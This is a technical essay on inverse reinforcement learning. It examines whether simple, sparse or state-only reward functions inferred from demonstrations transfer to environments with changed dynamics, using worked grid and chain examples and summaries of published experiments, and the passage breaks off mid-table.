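# Simple reward functions in inverse reinforcement learning and how well they transfer to new environments

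## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and the case for a simple one

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with observed behaviour and infers the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists applications that include learning helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot, predicting taxi routes and anticipating pedestrians' movements.

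Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so every method needs a way to choose among them. A common choice is to prefer a simple reward, in the hope that it will also produce sensible behaviour in environments without demonstrations. That hope combines several claims, some of which can be true while others are false.

### Policies, values and two ways of learning from a demonstrator

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and the dynamics T(s' | s, a), the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. For a car in motorway traffic, a state might hold the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, the actions might be degrees of braking and acceleration, and the dynamics would include how the other cars move in response.

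A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. The value of a policy from a start state s₀ is the total reward it collects on average, with later rewards counting for less:

V^π(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps away adds about 0.35 to a policy's value. An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy. IRL models the demonstrator as following an optimal or near-optimal policy for a reward function that nobody has written down.

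An agent can learn from a demonstrator without any reward. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy of a chosen form to recorded state–action pairs, minimizing a loss that measures how far the policy's actions depart from the demonstrator's (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). Its main weakness is covariate shift. Small errors carry the agent into states that the demonstrator never visited, where the policy has no training data and errs more. The resulting shortfall in performance can grow with the square of the length of the task (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*). Adversarial imitation instead trains a policy by trial in the environment until a classifier cannot tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

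IRL first infers a reward function and then looks for a policy that maximizes it. This takes a lot of computation, because the usual algorithms repeatedly solve a full reinforcement learning problem while they adjust the reward. But a planner can optimize the inferred reward in a different environment.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. The simplest example is a reward of zero in every state, which gives every policy a value of zero and so makes them all optimal, including the demonstrator's. The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, because multiplying it by a positive constant multiplies every policy's value by that constant and leaves their ranking unchanged.

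Potential shaping is less obvious. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace R by

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs. The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The value of every policy from s₀ therefore shifts by the same amount, so the optimal policy does not change.

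Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that differences in scale and shaping can be ignored because they never change the optimal policy. They contrast these with differences that do change it, though perhaps only in states absent from the demonstrations. The claim about scale and shaping is correct for the formula above, but it needs qualification when a method stores the reward in a table with no column for the next state.

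Suppose an agent at a junction can go right to a prize room or left to an empty room, and the episode ends after either. The true reward is 1 in the prize room and 0 elsewhere. Shaping it with Φ = 1 in the prize room and 0 elsewhere reduces the prize room's own reward to 0 and moves the incentive to the junction, where "right" now earns γ and "left" earns 0. Both rewards produce the same behaviour in this environment. Now suppose the junction changes so that "right" leads to the empty room and "left" to the prize. A reward table indexed by state and action still gives γ for "right", so an agent that plans afresh with it goes to the empty room, just as a copied policy would. If the table had also included the next state, it would have given γ for entering the prize room, and the agent would have gone left.

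Shaping is thus harmless in the environment where the learner inferred the reward but can do serious harm in another. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider rewards over state–action pairs and list shaping among the reward changes that a learner cannot detect from demonstrations under one set of dynamics, however many it collects. The same is true of reward changes at states the agent can never reach.

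The rewards consistent with a demonstrator's policy, called the feasible set, lead to different policies in a new environment, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*. They show that a learner does not stay neutral by giving equal weight to every reward whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Some policies are optimal for a larger share of those rewards than others, so this weighting favours certain policies before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli correct the weighting and plan with an average of the feasible rewards, so simplicity is only one possible way to choose among them. Ng and Russell chose heuristics that separate the observed policy from its rivals as sharply as possible, in a linear programme to which they could add a penalty that pushes most of the reward's entries to zero.

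### Noisy demonstrators

People make mistakes, and a model of strictly optimal behaviour gives any mistaken action probability zero, so one slip can rule out the true reward. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced, replaces the optimal policy with a soft-optimal one, which maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomizing. Under this policy, π(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the value, bonus included, of taking action a and carrying on soft-optimally, and λ sets the amount of noise. Actions almost as good as the best are almost as likely, and an action's probability falls exponentially as its value drops. For rewards that are weighted sums of features (measured quantities such as speed or distance to the next car), Gleave and Toyer derive the same rule by choosing the most random policy among those whose expected feature totals match the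 demonstrator's. The zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it now predicts uniformly random actions, and for a fixed λ the scale of the reward also affects the policy. Shaping still leaves the policy unchanged, because the bonus does not contain the reward and the shaping terms cancel as before, so the policy does not determine a unique reward. Lazzati and Metelli note this non-uniqueness for strictly optimal demonstrators, for soft-optimal ones, and for a variant that applies the exponential rule to ordinary optimal values.

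### The claim that rewards travel better than policies

The founding argument for IRL comes from Ng and Russell, whom Swamy and colleagues quote: a reward function defines a task better than a policy does because it is more "succinct, robust, and transferable". Ng and Russell presented this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning as a whole, so the three claimed advantages need separate support.

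Succinctness refers to how short a description is. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells with one exit, a policy table needs 10,000 entries, while the reward can be specified by a single number on the exit cell. Part of this difference in length comes from leaving out the dynamics and the planner, which are needed to turn the reward into behaviour. For some tasks, the policy is shorter than the reward (for example, "keep to the right-hand wall").

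Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that a reward is more robust than a learned policy to small changes in the environment. They say that even a slight change, such as a different level of noise in the dynamics, probably makes the policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it, whereas the reward is unaffected. "Unusable" seems too strong to me as a general rule, and the experiments at the end of this section include a case where copied policies held up well.

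Transferability concerns larger moves, to another agent or to a problem with additional states. Arora and Doshi expect that a learned reward needs only to be extended to the new states, while a policy may have to be discarded entirely. The junction example shows that a succinct reward is not guaranteed to transfer this way. The shaped reward has one non-zero entry, like the true reward, but it fails as soon as the doors change.

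The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to IRL for general readers, repeats the claim for self-driving cars and adds that the details of the human policy need not be known if the reward function is right. Nearly all the difficulty is in getting the right reward function. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the same idea and observe that, because the inferred reward is not unique, it is unclear whether it will carry over to new dynamics at all. Imitating the expert well does not prove that it will. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover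 that reward. This is enough for an apprentice that stays in the same environment, but it means that success there is weak evidence about the reward.

Swamy and colleagues credit IRL with three benefits, only one of which has much to do with simplicity. A small class of reward functions narrows the search to policies that are nearly optimal for some member of the class, and having fewer candidates makes the inferred reward less likely to fit accidents of the training data. The other two benefits are reuse of one reward across many problems and protection against compounding errors. That protection comes from the learner's practice in the environment during training, so a complicated reward would provide it just as well.

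### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers call a reward simple when it has few parameters, when most of its entries are zero, when it depends on few inputs (for instance, the state but not the action), or when it has a short description. These properties often occur together, but not always. The table compares five rewards on the 100 by 100 grid.

| Reward | Parameters | Non-zero entries | Inputs | Description |
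|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at the exit, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 1 cell | state | one clause |
| 0 at the exit, −1 elsewhere | 1 | 9,999 cells | state | one clause |
| separate values on 50 scattered cells | 50 | 50 cells | state | a list of places and values |
| 1 for pressing "right" in one cell | 1 | 1 cell–action pair | state and action | one clause |
| a neural network's score for the view from each cell | millions | nearly all cells | state | the network's weights |

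The rewards in the top two rows differ by a constant. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the value of every policy by 1/(1 − γ), so the two rewards produce identical behaviour. Yet one is as sparse as a reward can be and the other is almost entirely non-zero, because sparsity depends on where zero is set. The parameter count depends on which features are available, since a single weight on "is this the exit?" is enough only if somebody has already supplied that feature. Description length also depends on the language used to write the description.

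A reward for pressing "right" in one cell is as simple as the exit reward on every measure except the number of inputs. It is also the kind of reward that failed at the junction. A sparsity penalty would penalise it no more than the exit reward, while a rule that rewards may depend only on the state would exclude it. Evidence that one kind of simplicity helps transfer is therefore not evidence that the other kinds do.

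### Kinds of new environment

Transfer can mean starting from a new state in an otherwise unchanged environment. A policy that is optimal in every state remains optimal, but a cloned policy may fail because the demonstrations never passed through the new starting region. In this case, any advantage of learning a reward comes from filling gaps in the data.

Transfer is harder when the agent's goal changes, because the old reward is then wrong as a whole and only parts of it can carry over. For example, a taxi driver's dislike of toll roads can carry over when the destination changes.

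When the dynamics change, the states and the goal stay the same but the actions have different effects, as with a heavier load, a slippery floor or the rewired junction. The copied policy can then be wrong even where demonstrations were plentiful. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) presents a method designed to recover rewards that still work after such changes.

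A new place, such as a different map or road, has states that were not in training. A table of rewards by state has no entries for them, however sparse the table is, so transfer depends on features that the old and new places share. The formal problem in Lazzati and Metelli allows a new start state, new dynamics, a new discount factor and added cost constraints, but it keeps the states and actions fixed, so it does not cover new places.

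Arora and Doshi recommend measuring success by the gap in value between the demonstrator's policy and the learned one, with both values calculated under the true reward. The gap is zero when two policies differ but are equally good, so the measure suits researchers who want to produce good behaviour. However, it requires knowing the true reward, which is mainly possible in simulation. A researcher who wants to predict a person's behaviour can count matching actions instead, though a policy that matches most actions may still be wrong in the one state that decided the outcome.

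### A comparison with three arms

A test of whether simplicity helps a reward transfer needs to compare a copied policy, an unconstrained inferred reward and a simple inferred reward, all learned from the same demonstrations and tested in the same new environment. If it compared only the copied policy and the simple reward, a better result for the simple reward could be due to its simplicity, to the use of any reward at all, or to extra access to the new environment. Transferring a reward means optimizing it again, which requires the new environment's transition probabilities, a simulator of it, or many trials in it, while the copied policy gets none of these.

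The copied policy measures how much of the demonstrated behaviour still works unchanged. The unconstrained reward gets the same planner and the same access as the simple one, so its lead over the copied policy measures the benefit of inferring a reward and planning again. Only the gap between the simple and unconstrained rewards can be attributed to simplicity. An algorithm without constraints must still return some reward from the feasible set, and a bad choice would make that gap overstate the benefit of simplicity. Lazzati and Metelli describe methods that return an arbitrary member of the set as overly optimistic and cite experiments in which those methods generalized badly.

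The experiments by Villin and colleagues include this unequal access. They generated sets of ten small random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, with the same reward but different dynamics. After 100 demonstrated trajectories, they scored each method by its largest loss of value under the true reward across 1,000 unseen dynamics. They computed a new optimal policy from the inferred reward for each of these dynamics, but used the cloned policy unchanged. The inferred reward had a free parameter for every state–action pair and was not constrained to be simple.

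Cloning still did better when both methods had learned from a single set of dynamics. Its worst loss was 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the inferred reward, when the training sets were uniformly diverse, and 0.20 compared with 0.24 when their diversity was uneven. Access to the new environment is evidently not enough, because good planning does not correct a wrong reward. The cloned policies also stayed competitive with the inferred rewards in a separate test, where all the training environments revealed the same information about the reward.

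With demonstrations from uniformly diverse sets of dynamics, inferring a reward from all ten environments in turn cut its worst loss to 0.03. RIME, an imitation method that learns one policy from demonstrations under varied dynamics and never replans, reached 0.05, so most of the improvement over single-environment cloning did not require transferring a reward. With unevenly diverse sets, RIME's worst loss was 0.24, no better than that of the single-environment reward, while the reward inferred from all ten environments had a worst loss of 0.20, level with plain cloning.

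## Linear rewards and sparsity penalties

The rewards that Villin and colleagues inferred had a free parameter for every state–action pair, and demonstrations leave many of these parameters undetermined. IRL has two old remedies. One penalizes each reward in the table in proportion to its size, so that most entries fall to zero. The other writes the reward as a weighted sum of a few features and fits only the weights. Both shrink the set of candidate rewards, but a chain of three states shows that the remaining reward can still be wrong or uninformative in a changed environment.

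### Ng and Russell's linear programme

Ng and Russell begin with a learner that knows the dynamics and the demonstrator's whole policy, and with a reward R(s) that depends only on the state. Let a* be the demonstrated action in a state, P_a(s) the row of next-state probabilities after action a in state s, and P* the matrix of those rows under the demonstrated policy. The values of the demonstrated policy satisfy V = R + γP*V, so V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better next states:

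g(s, a) = (P_a*(s) − P_a(s)) · (I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every state s and every other action a.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this from the definition of an optimal policy. The agent collects R(s) whichever action it takes, so R(s) cancels and only the next states matter.

Every condition is linear in R, and R = 0 satisfies them all. To get past the zero reward, Ng and Russell maximize

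Σ_s min_a g(s, a) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|, subject to g(s, a) ≥ 0 and |R(s)| ≤ Rmax,

where the minimum runs over the actions other than a*. (This is the form in which Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the programme.) The first sum grows when the demonstrated action beats its nearest rival by a wide margin. The bound Rmax stops that margin from growing for ever, and λ sets the price of reward.

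An absolute-value penalty rises by λ per unit of a reward's size, even near zero, so an entry stays at exactly zero unless each unit of it widens the value gaps by more than λ. A squared penalty is almost flat near zero, so it shrinks entries without removing them.

### A three-state chain

Put states 1, 2 and 3 in a row. The demonstrator moves right and stays in state 3 on arrival. The other action moves left, or stays put in state 1. With γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1, the demonstrator's values are

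V3 = 10R3, V2 = R2 + 9R3, V1 = R1 + 0.9R2 + 8.1R3,

and the value gaps are

- in state 1: V2 − V1 = −R1 + 0.1R2 + 0.9R3
- in state 2: V3 − V1 = −R1 − 0.9R2 + 1.9R3
- in state 3: V3 − V2 = −R2 + R3

They sum to −2R1 − 1.8R2 + 3.8R3. An entry goes to its limit if the absolute value of its coefficient exceeds λ, and to zero otherwise. All the resulting rewards satisfy the three conditions.

State 3 is now closed, so moving right from state 2 leaves the agent in state 2. The table gives the predictions for an agent that must stay in the chain and for one that can also leave permanently and receive no further reward.

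| λ | (R1, R2, R3) | State 3 closed | State 3 closed, leaving allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.8 | (−1, −1, 1) | no preference | leaves at once |
| 1.8 to 2 | (−1, 0, 1) | goes to state 2 | avoids state 1, otherwise no preference |
| 2 to 3.8 | (0, 0, 1) | no preference | no preference |
| above 3.8 | (0, 0, 0) | no preference | no preference |

The three non-zero rewards predict identical behaviour in the original chain. After the closure, the sparsest one gives the same value to everything the agent can still do. During the inference, a zero meant only that the programme could fit the demonstrations at a low penalty without that entry, but a planner in the new environment treats it as indifference.

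Dropping the penalty does not help. The reward (−1, −1, 1) is twice (0, 0, 1) minus a constant, so in a task that never ends the two rewards rank all policies the same way under any dynamics. The programme is also strongly biased when λ = 0, because the first sum pushes every entry to its limit. An experiment that compares λ = 0 with a large λ therefore has no unbiased baseline.

A copied policy would keep pressing "right" and end up in state 2, the same outcome as under the middle reward. This matches what the demonstrator would do if the true reward is (0, 0.5, 1), but not if it is (0.5, 0, 1), because the demonstrator would then return to state 1. Both rewards produce the original demonstrations, so no method can tell them apart without an assumption from outside the data.

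### Matching features

Unlike a table, a reward built from features can apply to unfamiliar states. Abbeel and Ng assume that R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists k known features, each between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights w sum to at most 1. The value of a policy is then a weighted sum too:

V^π = w · μ(π), with μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average. Suppose the learner's vector lies within a distance ε of the demonstrator's. Then

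|w · μ(learner) − w · μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(learner) − μ(demonstrator)‖₂ ≤ ε,

because the length of w is never more than the sum of its absolute values. The inequality holds for every w in the class at once. A learner that matches the feature counts therefore performs within ε of the demonstrator under the true reward, whichever member of the class that is.

Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin, then adds the optimal policy for those weights to the list. It stops when the margin falls to ε. A person can then choose a policy from the list, or the learner can mix the policies to bring their average counts as close as possible to the demonstrator's. The numbers of rounds and demonstrations that the proofs require grow with the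 number of features k, not with the number of states.

The weights are a by-product of this search. In the chain example, with one feature per state and a start in state 1, the demonstrator's counts are (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the arbitrary first policy always moves left, its counts are (10, 0, 0), and the algorithm's first weights are proportional to the demonstrator's counts minus these, (−9, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy shuttles between states 1 and 2, the weights are proportional to about (−4.3, −3.8, 8.1). Either way, the algorithm finds the demonstrator's policy in one round and stops. Once state 3 closes, the two sets of weights favour state 2 over state 1 to very different degrees, only because the algorithm started from different policies.

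The bound on the loss also applies only where the learner has matched the counts. Nobody knows what counts the demonstrator would produce in a new environment, so the result there depends on the weights. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator illustrates the risk. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The weights mostly look sensible, with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road in the considerate style. In another style, the driver kept to the right lane, swerved onto the right verge to avoid cars, and never touched the left lane or the left verge. The learned weights were −0.057 for the left lane and −0.005 for the left verge, so with other features equal, driving on the left verge earns a higher reward than driving in the left lane. The demonstration contains no evidence for or against that preference.

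Linearity alone doesn't restrict the reward, since any reward is linear if every state–action pair has its own feature. The restriction comes from the list of features, which a person chooses. Abbeel and Ng tested the value of knowing which features matter on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 blocks, about a tenth of which had non-zero reward. One version of their algorithm had a feature for every block. Another had features only for the blocks with non-zero reward, without the sizes of those rewards, and it needed fewer demonstrations. Their bound on the number of demonstrations also falls with fewer features. For a loss of at most 10% of the largest possible value, with 95% confidence, it gives about 100,000 demonstrated trajectories with 64 features and about 6,600 with six.

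If the feature list omits something the demonstrator cares about, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error the omission causes in any state. This bound also applies only to the training environment. For example, if no road freezes during training, a demonstrator who hates ice behaves the same as one who doesn't care about it.

### Penalties as priors

Bayesian IRL, which The Gradient lists among the methods that built on Ng and Russell's framework, treats simplicity as a belief about rewards held before seeing any behaviour. The learner multiplies a prior probability for each reward by the probability of the demonstrations under it. A Laplace prior gives each entry a density proportional to exp(−|R(s)|/b), so the logarithm of the product is

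log P(demonstrations | R) − (1/b) Σ_s |R(s)| + constant.

The most probable reward is therefore an L1-penalized fit with λ = 1/b, where 1/λ is the typical size of reward that the researcher expects. On this interpretation, the penalty should help when most true rewards are close to zero, a condition that experimenters can vary in randomly generated problems. Ng and Russell's programme only resembles such a fit, because a sum of value gaps is not the logarithm of a probability.

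The correspondence holds only at the peak of the posterior distribution. A Laplace prior is continuous, so the probability that a reward entry is exactly zero is zero both before and after the demonstrations are observed. The estimate contains exact zeros because the prior density has a sharp corner at zero and the method reports only the single most probable reward.

On the chain, the demonstrations require only that R2 ≤ R3 and R1 ≤ 0.1R2 + 0.9R3 (the condition for state 2 follows from these). Under a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the probability that the demonstrator prefers state 2 to state 1 is then 1/1.9, or about 53%. A planner that used the average reward under this distribution would go to state 2 when state 3 closed. The sparse reward (0, 0, 1) gives states 1 and 2 equal value, which has probability zero under the distribution. For prediction in new environments, I would rather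 have the distribution than its sparsest member, even though here the distribution only slightly favors state 2.

### Sparsity and errors in the dynamics

Komanduru and Honorio also use the L1 norm, but to address errors in the dynamics, which a learner usually estimates from sampled transitions. Ng and Russell's conditions allow a value gap of exactly zero, so a small estimation error can make the gap negative. The inferred reward then no longer produces the demonstrated policy.

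Their analysis is geometric. Each value gap is a vector of coefficients multiplied by R (for state 1 of the chain, the vector is (−1, 0.1, 0.9)), and a reward fits when all these vectors lie on one side of a plane through the origin. If the origin lies inside the region that the vectors span, no reward except zero fits. If it lies on the boundary, at least one gap is always zero, and no finite number of samples guarantees a correct answer. If it lies outside, some reward makes every gap strictly positive. For this last case Komanduru and Honorio propose a support-vector machine, a classifier that separates points by a margin, with an L1 objective:

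minimize Σ_s |R(s)|, subject to ĝ(s, a) ≥ 1 for every state s and every other action a,

where ĝ is the value gap under the estimated dynamics. If no coefficient is off by more than ε, the true gap is at least 1 − ε Σ|R(s)|. A smaller total thus tolerates a larger error. Let β be the largest minimum gap that any reward with a total of 1 can achieve. An error of up to β/2 is then harmless, and a number of samples of the order of n² log(nk)/β² is enough to reach it, for n states and k actions, provided that every state is reachable from the start in one step with some minimum probability.

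The chain's solution under this method is (−0.1, 0, 1), with an L1 total of 1.1 and β ≈ 0.91. The reward (0, 0, 1.11) also meets the conditions and has only one non-zero entry, but its total is slightly larger, so the reward with the smallest L1 total is not always the sparsest. When state 3 closes, (−0.1, 0, 1) sends the agent to state 2, while the linear programme's sparsest non-zero answer gives it no preference, even though both methods used an L1 term and the same demonstrations.

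Komanduru and Honorio compared the two methods on 30 random problems with five states and five actions, and on 30 with seven states and seven actions. Once the number of samples passed their bound, the support-vector reward produced the demonstrated policy in almost every trial, while the linear programme's reward did so far less often. Both methods penalize the L1 norm, so the difference is probably due to the compulsory margin. The discount factor was only 0.1, so later rewards counted for very little in these problems.

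This result has limited bearing on transfer because it guarantees only that the demonstrated policy remains optimal for the inferred reward when the true dynamics differ slightly from the estimated ones. Copying the demonstrated policy would work equally well in that case. The reward could be more useful than a copied policy only where the dynamics change enough to require different behaviour.

### Sparse rewards implied by a cloned policy

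A learner can apply a sparsity prior without ever writing down a reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, describe a form of behaviour cloning by Piot and colleagues that does this. The learner represents a soft-optimal policy by its action values Q, with the noise level set to 1. Given the dynamics, any such Q implies a reward:

R_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[log Σ_a' exp(Q(s', a'))].

Plain cloning fits Q in the demonstrated states and leaves it arbitrary elsewhere. Piot and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of |R_Q(s, a)|, where R_Q is the reward implied by Q. Where this reward is zero, Q(s, a) equals the discounted value of the states that follow, so high values spread backwards from the demonstrated states to the states that lead there. Following these values can lead an agent that has strayed back to the demonstrated states.

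Reddy and colleagues work with continuous states and need a smooth objective, so they estimate the penalty from samples and square it. On the chain, a squared penalty with λ = 2 would turn Ng and Russell's answer into (−0.5, −0.45, 0.95), which is small but no longer has exact zeros. Reddy and colleagues derive SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) from this regularized cloning. SQIL is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the demonstrated transitions and 0 for the agent's own transitions.

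In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, plain cloning landed in 7% of episodes, regularized cloning in 66% and SQIL in 89% when training used a start position absent from the demonstrations. From the original start position, all three succeeded in 88% to 93% of episodes. These results at first suggest a large benefit from a sparse reward.

The other conditions in the experiment suggest that most of the improvement came instead from practice and knowledge of the dynamics. SQIL without any experience of its own reached 12%. With that experience but with γ set to zero, which removes all information about transitions, it reached 41%, although the rewards were still 1 and 0. An adversarial imitation method, whose learned reward had no sparsity prior, reached 67%, level with regularized cloning. Unlike the cloned policy, all the successful methods practised from the new start position.

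### Rewards that change rarely, or that use few features

Simplicity has more work to do when the reward itself can change over time. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider a soft-optimal demonstrator who acts for T steps under a reward r_t(s, a) that may differ at every step. They start from a known result. The rewards that produce a policy π are exactly those of the form

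r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s')],

where ν is any function of time and state with ν_T = 0. To choose ν is to choose a shaping of log π, and Shehab and colleagues choose the one that makes the reward simplest, in either of two senses.

One sense of simplicity is that the reward should switch as few times as possible, which means maximizing the number of zeros among the differences r_{t+1} − r_t. This problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time, although problems of this kind are usually intractable and researchers replace the count with an L1 norm. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, using bisection to find the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain. Each trial in the bisection involves solving a system of linear equations. The algorithm then puts a switch at the start of that stretch and repeats the search on the remaining steps.

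The greedy choice is safe for two reasons. First, whether one reward can explain a stretch does not depend on the values at the end of it, so the algorithm's earlier choices never restrict its later ones. Second, each switch comes as early as any valid solution allows, so no other solution can cover the whole period with fewer switches. The published proof of the first point adjusts only the last reward in the stretch, but the proof needs the reward to stay constant. Shifting ν by the same function of the state at every step repairs the argument, so the theorem stands. Within each stretch the algorithm accepts any constant reward that fits, so the criterion determines the number of switches but can leave the rewards ambiguous.

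With the exact policy, the algorithm found all five switches in ten random tests on a grid of 25 cells over 50 steps. When given demonstrations instead, it recovered the switches perfectly from 8 million trajectories, but found an average of only 3.5 from 1 million and 1.1 from 200,000. It never overestimated the number of switches. Shehab and colleagues regard this as a merit because scarce data lead to a simpler explanation, but in these tests the simpler explanation was wrong.

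In the other sense of simplicity, the rewards at all times are mixtures of a few features, which the learner has to discover. If the rewards for each time step form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the matrix's rank. Minimizing rank is hard too, so Shehab and colleagues minimize the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This applies the L1 idea to the singular values, to push most of them to zero. Unlike the algorithm for switches, this method is not guaranteed to find the true minimum.

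Their test used a reward with two features, a home cell and a water cell, whose weights drifted at random. The method recovered both features, judged after aligning them with the true ones. They then planned with the inferred reward in two altered grids, one with walls and one with sticky cells that held the agent in place 80% of the time. The scores below are log-likelihoods of the behaviour that the true reward produces in each new grid, so higher is better. These scores appear to be averages per action, in which case guessing uniformly among the five actions would score −1.61.

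| Policy tested in the new grid | Walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| copied from the original grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| planned with a reward from dynamic IRL | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| planned with one constant reward from maximum-entropy IRL | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between the copied policy and the true reward's policy in the grid with walls, and 73% in the grid with sticky cells. Replanning was not enough by itself, since the copied policy did better than replanning with either rival reward in the grid with walls, and better than replanning with the constant reward in both grids.

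The copied policy also shows how well one unconstrained inferred reward would transfer. Setting ν = 0 gives the reward log π, which explains the demonstrations perfectly. Its soft-optimal policy under any dynamics is π, because every state then has a soft value of zero. A learner that inferred log π and replanned in the new grid would therefore score the same as the copied policy. The low-rank reward scored better with the same access to the new grid, so in this experiment the constraint helped beyond the effect of replanning. Other unconstrained choices of ν might have scored better than log π, but Shehab and colleagues did not try them.

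The maximum-entropy baseline was simpler than the low-rank reward in some respects, since it used one reward for all 50 steps and depended on the state alone. It also had the true features as an input. It scored worst with sticky cells and second worst with walls, presumably because the true reward changed over time. The true reward satisfied the low-rank constraint by construction. The experiment covered one reward on one small grid, learned from the exact policy, and it supports the claim that a constraint helps when it is true of the demonstrator, which is narrower than the claim that simple rewards transfer.

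### Sparsity depends on the representation

All these penalties depend on a reward having a definite sparsity. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) show how easily potential shaping can change it. They take a 10 by 10 grid with a reward of 1 on a goal cell and 0 elsewhere, and add shaping based on the distance to the goal. If the potential is minus the distance and γ = 0.9, then from ten steps away a move towards the goal earns 1.9, staying put earns 1 and a move away earns 0.1. Almost every transition now has a nonzero reward. Because the shaped reward can depend on the next state, it still produces the same optimal policy as the original under any dynamics.

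Jenner and Gleave also offer a partial answer. They search over all potentials for the one that minimizes the average absolute reward, which gives the sparsest member of each family of equivalent rewards by that measure. The search largely recovered the original goal reward, even after random shaping. On the chain, a constant potential turns (−1, −1, 1) into (0, 0, 2), which lowers the total absolute reward over the six possible transitions from 6 to 4. A further potential of 2 on state 3 lowers it to 3.6. Sparsity then becomes a property of the whole family. Members of one family transfer equally well, so choosing the sparsest makes the reward easier to read but does not improve transfer.

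Jenner and Gleave applied the same search to rewards learned from synthetic preferences and to rewards learned from demonstrations by the adversarial method of Fu, Luo and Levine. In the grid environments, both stayed noisy, and the rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the true reward than those learned from preferences. They conclude that the methods had not learned an equivalent of the true reward, because the search would have recovered the true reward from it.

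No such search can determine which features to count. With one feature per cell, the chain's simplest reward is (0, 0, 1), which gives the agent no preference between states 1 and 2 once state 3 closes. With a single feature for how far right the agent is, the simplest reward is (0, 0.5, 1), which then sends the agent to state 2. Both rewards have one non-zero weight. The choice of units also affects an L1 penalty, because a distance in kilometres needs a weight a thousand times larger than the same distance in metres, which makes its penalty a thousand times larger. Anyone who fits an L1-regularized reward has to make these choices, including the researchers who built such a model for Google Maps.

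An L1 penalty can even favour the wrong reward. At the junction with the prize room, the true reward and the shaped reward each have one non-zero entry and explain the demonstrations equally well. The shaped entry is γ, which is less than 1, so the penalty selects the shaped reward, which fails when the doors change.

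## State-only rewards and the separation of goals from dynamics

Restricting the reward to depend only on the current state rules out the shaped reward that the L1 penalty selected at the junction. This restriction does not limit how many parameters or non-zero entries the reward can have.

### How a reward on actions absorbs the dynamics

Let V*(s) be the total reward that an optimal policy collects from state s, and Q*(s, a) the total if the agent takes action a first and then acts optimally. The advantage, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The demonstrator's policy is optimal when the advantage is used as the reward. But the advantage depends on the training dynamics, because Q* and V* depend on where each action leads in the training environment.

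Suppose an agent at A can go left to B or right to C, and can go back to A from either. In training, "forward" leads from B to the goal G, but at C a wall blocks it and the agent stays in place. The true reward is 1 at G, where the episode ends, and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the values are 1 at G, 0.9 at B, 0.81 at A and 0.729 at C. The advantage of going right is therefore 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. At test, the wall moves from C to B.

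| State and action | Training outcome | Advantage in training | Test outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left | B | 0 | B |
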